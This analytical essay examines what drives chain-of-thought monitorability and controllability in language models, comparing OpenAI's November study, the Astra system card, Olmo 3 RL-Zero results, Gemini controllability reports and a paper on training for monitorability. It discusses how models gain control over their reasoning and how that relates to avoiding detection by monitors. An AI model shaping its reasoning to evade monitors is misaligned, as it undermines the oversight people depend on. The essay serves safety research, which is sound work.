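OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) considers these influences together. It measures monitorability indirectly, through controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale up models.

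In the March result, by contrast, controllability fell with more RL. Both findings can be true if the effect of RL varies. The March result comes from a small base model trained with RL on mathematics alone, while OpenAI's frontier models are much larger and are trained on many kinds of tasks. Some of those tasks may reward precise control over text, which could carry over to the reasoning. Nobody has shown that this happened in Astra.

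The effect of RL seems to have changed even among OpenAI's models. According to the system card, Astra's controllability increased during RL, "unlike previous models". OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September, but it was fairly confident that graders had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Accidental grading, which it had reported for earlier models, is therefore an unlikely explanation.

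The increase did go together with the growth in no-CoT capability. The link is easy to understand for some instructions. A model can obey "think about anything else" and still answer correctly only if it doesn't need the text to find the answer. The same may be true to a lesser degree of other instructions, since a model that needs less of its text to solve the problem can adapt the text more freely to a requested form.

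If model-generated training data includes reasoning traces that follow instructions about their form, models could become more controllable by imitating them. If this guess about the mechanism is right, the ability could pass from one generation of models to the next without further RL.

Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of the November study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding detection in tests. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, instruction-following data helped to raise monitorability, but the same data might also teach a model to follow instructions about its own reasoning. RL could then make reasoning easier to monitor while also giving the model more control over it.

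### How much of the change is due to RL?

No single percentage can describe RL's share of the change, because the causes affect different measures.

| Cause | Controllability | Capability without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RL | fell more than tenfold in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, rose during Astra's training | rose alongside controllability in Astra, cause unclear |
| Model-generated data | can raise it, according to OpenAI | no clear result |
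| Lower base-model perplexity | no clear result | raises it |
| Architecture | not the reason for Astra's increase, according to OpenAI | some changes raise it |

The best evidence for RL's own contribution is the rise in controllability during Astra's training, since pretraining and architecture stay the same throughout a run. Pretraining and architecture may still affect how strongly the model responds to RL. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't account for the change in controllability, but that doesn't apply to no-CoT capability, which OpenAI linked to some architectural changes in its November study.

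The causes are much harder to separate by comparing finished models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the perplexity OpenAI published for its base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that period, OpenAI's progress came mostly from RL and other post-training. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved substantially by GPT-6.2.

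If those figures are right, the reassuring results of December 2025 come from a period when OpenAI was adding a lot of RL to base models of roughly constant quality. Monitorability declined after pretraining had started to improve again. This timing suggests that RL alone may not have been enough to cause the decline, but the evidence is weak because the RL runs and the architecture probably changed over the same months. The perplexity figures also came from a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact.

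Other companies' models don't follow the same timeline. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, which nobody had noticed because it came out before CoT-Control existed. He adds that even the weaker Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's. High controllability therefore doesn't require Astra's level of capability, and differences between developers' training methods may matter as much as the amount of RL.

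RL's effect on monitorability can also depend on what it rewards. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a post-training stage with a mutual-information reward to three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the extra training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.
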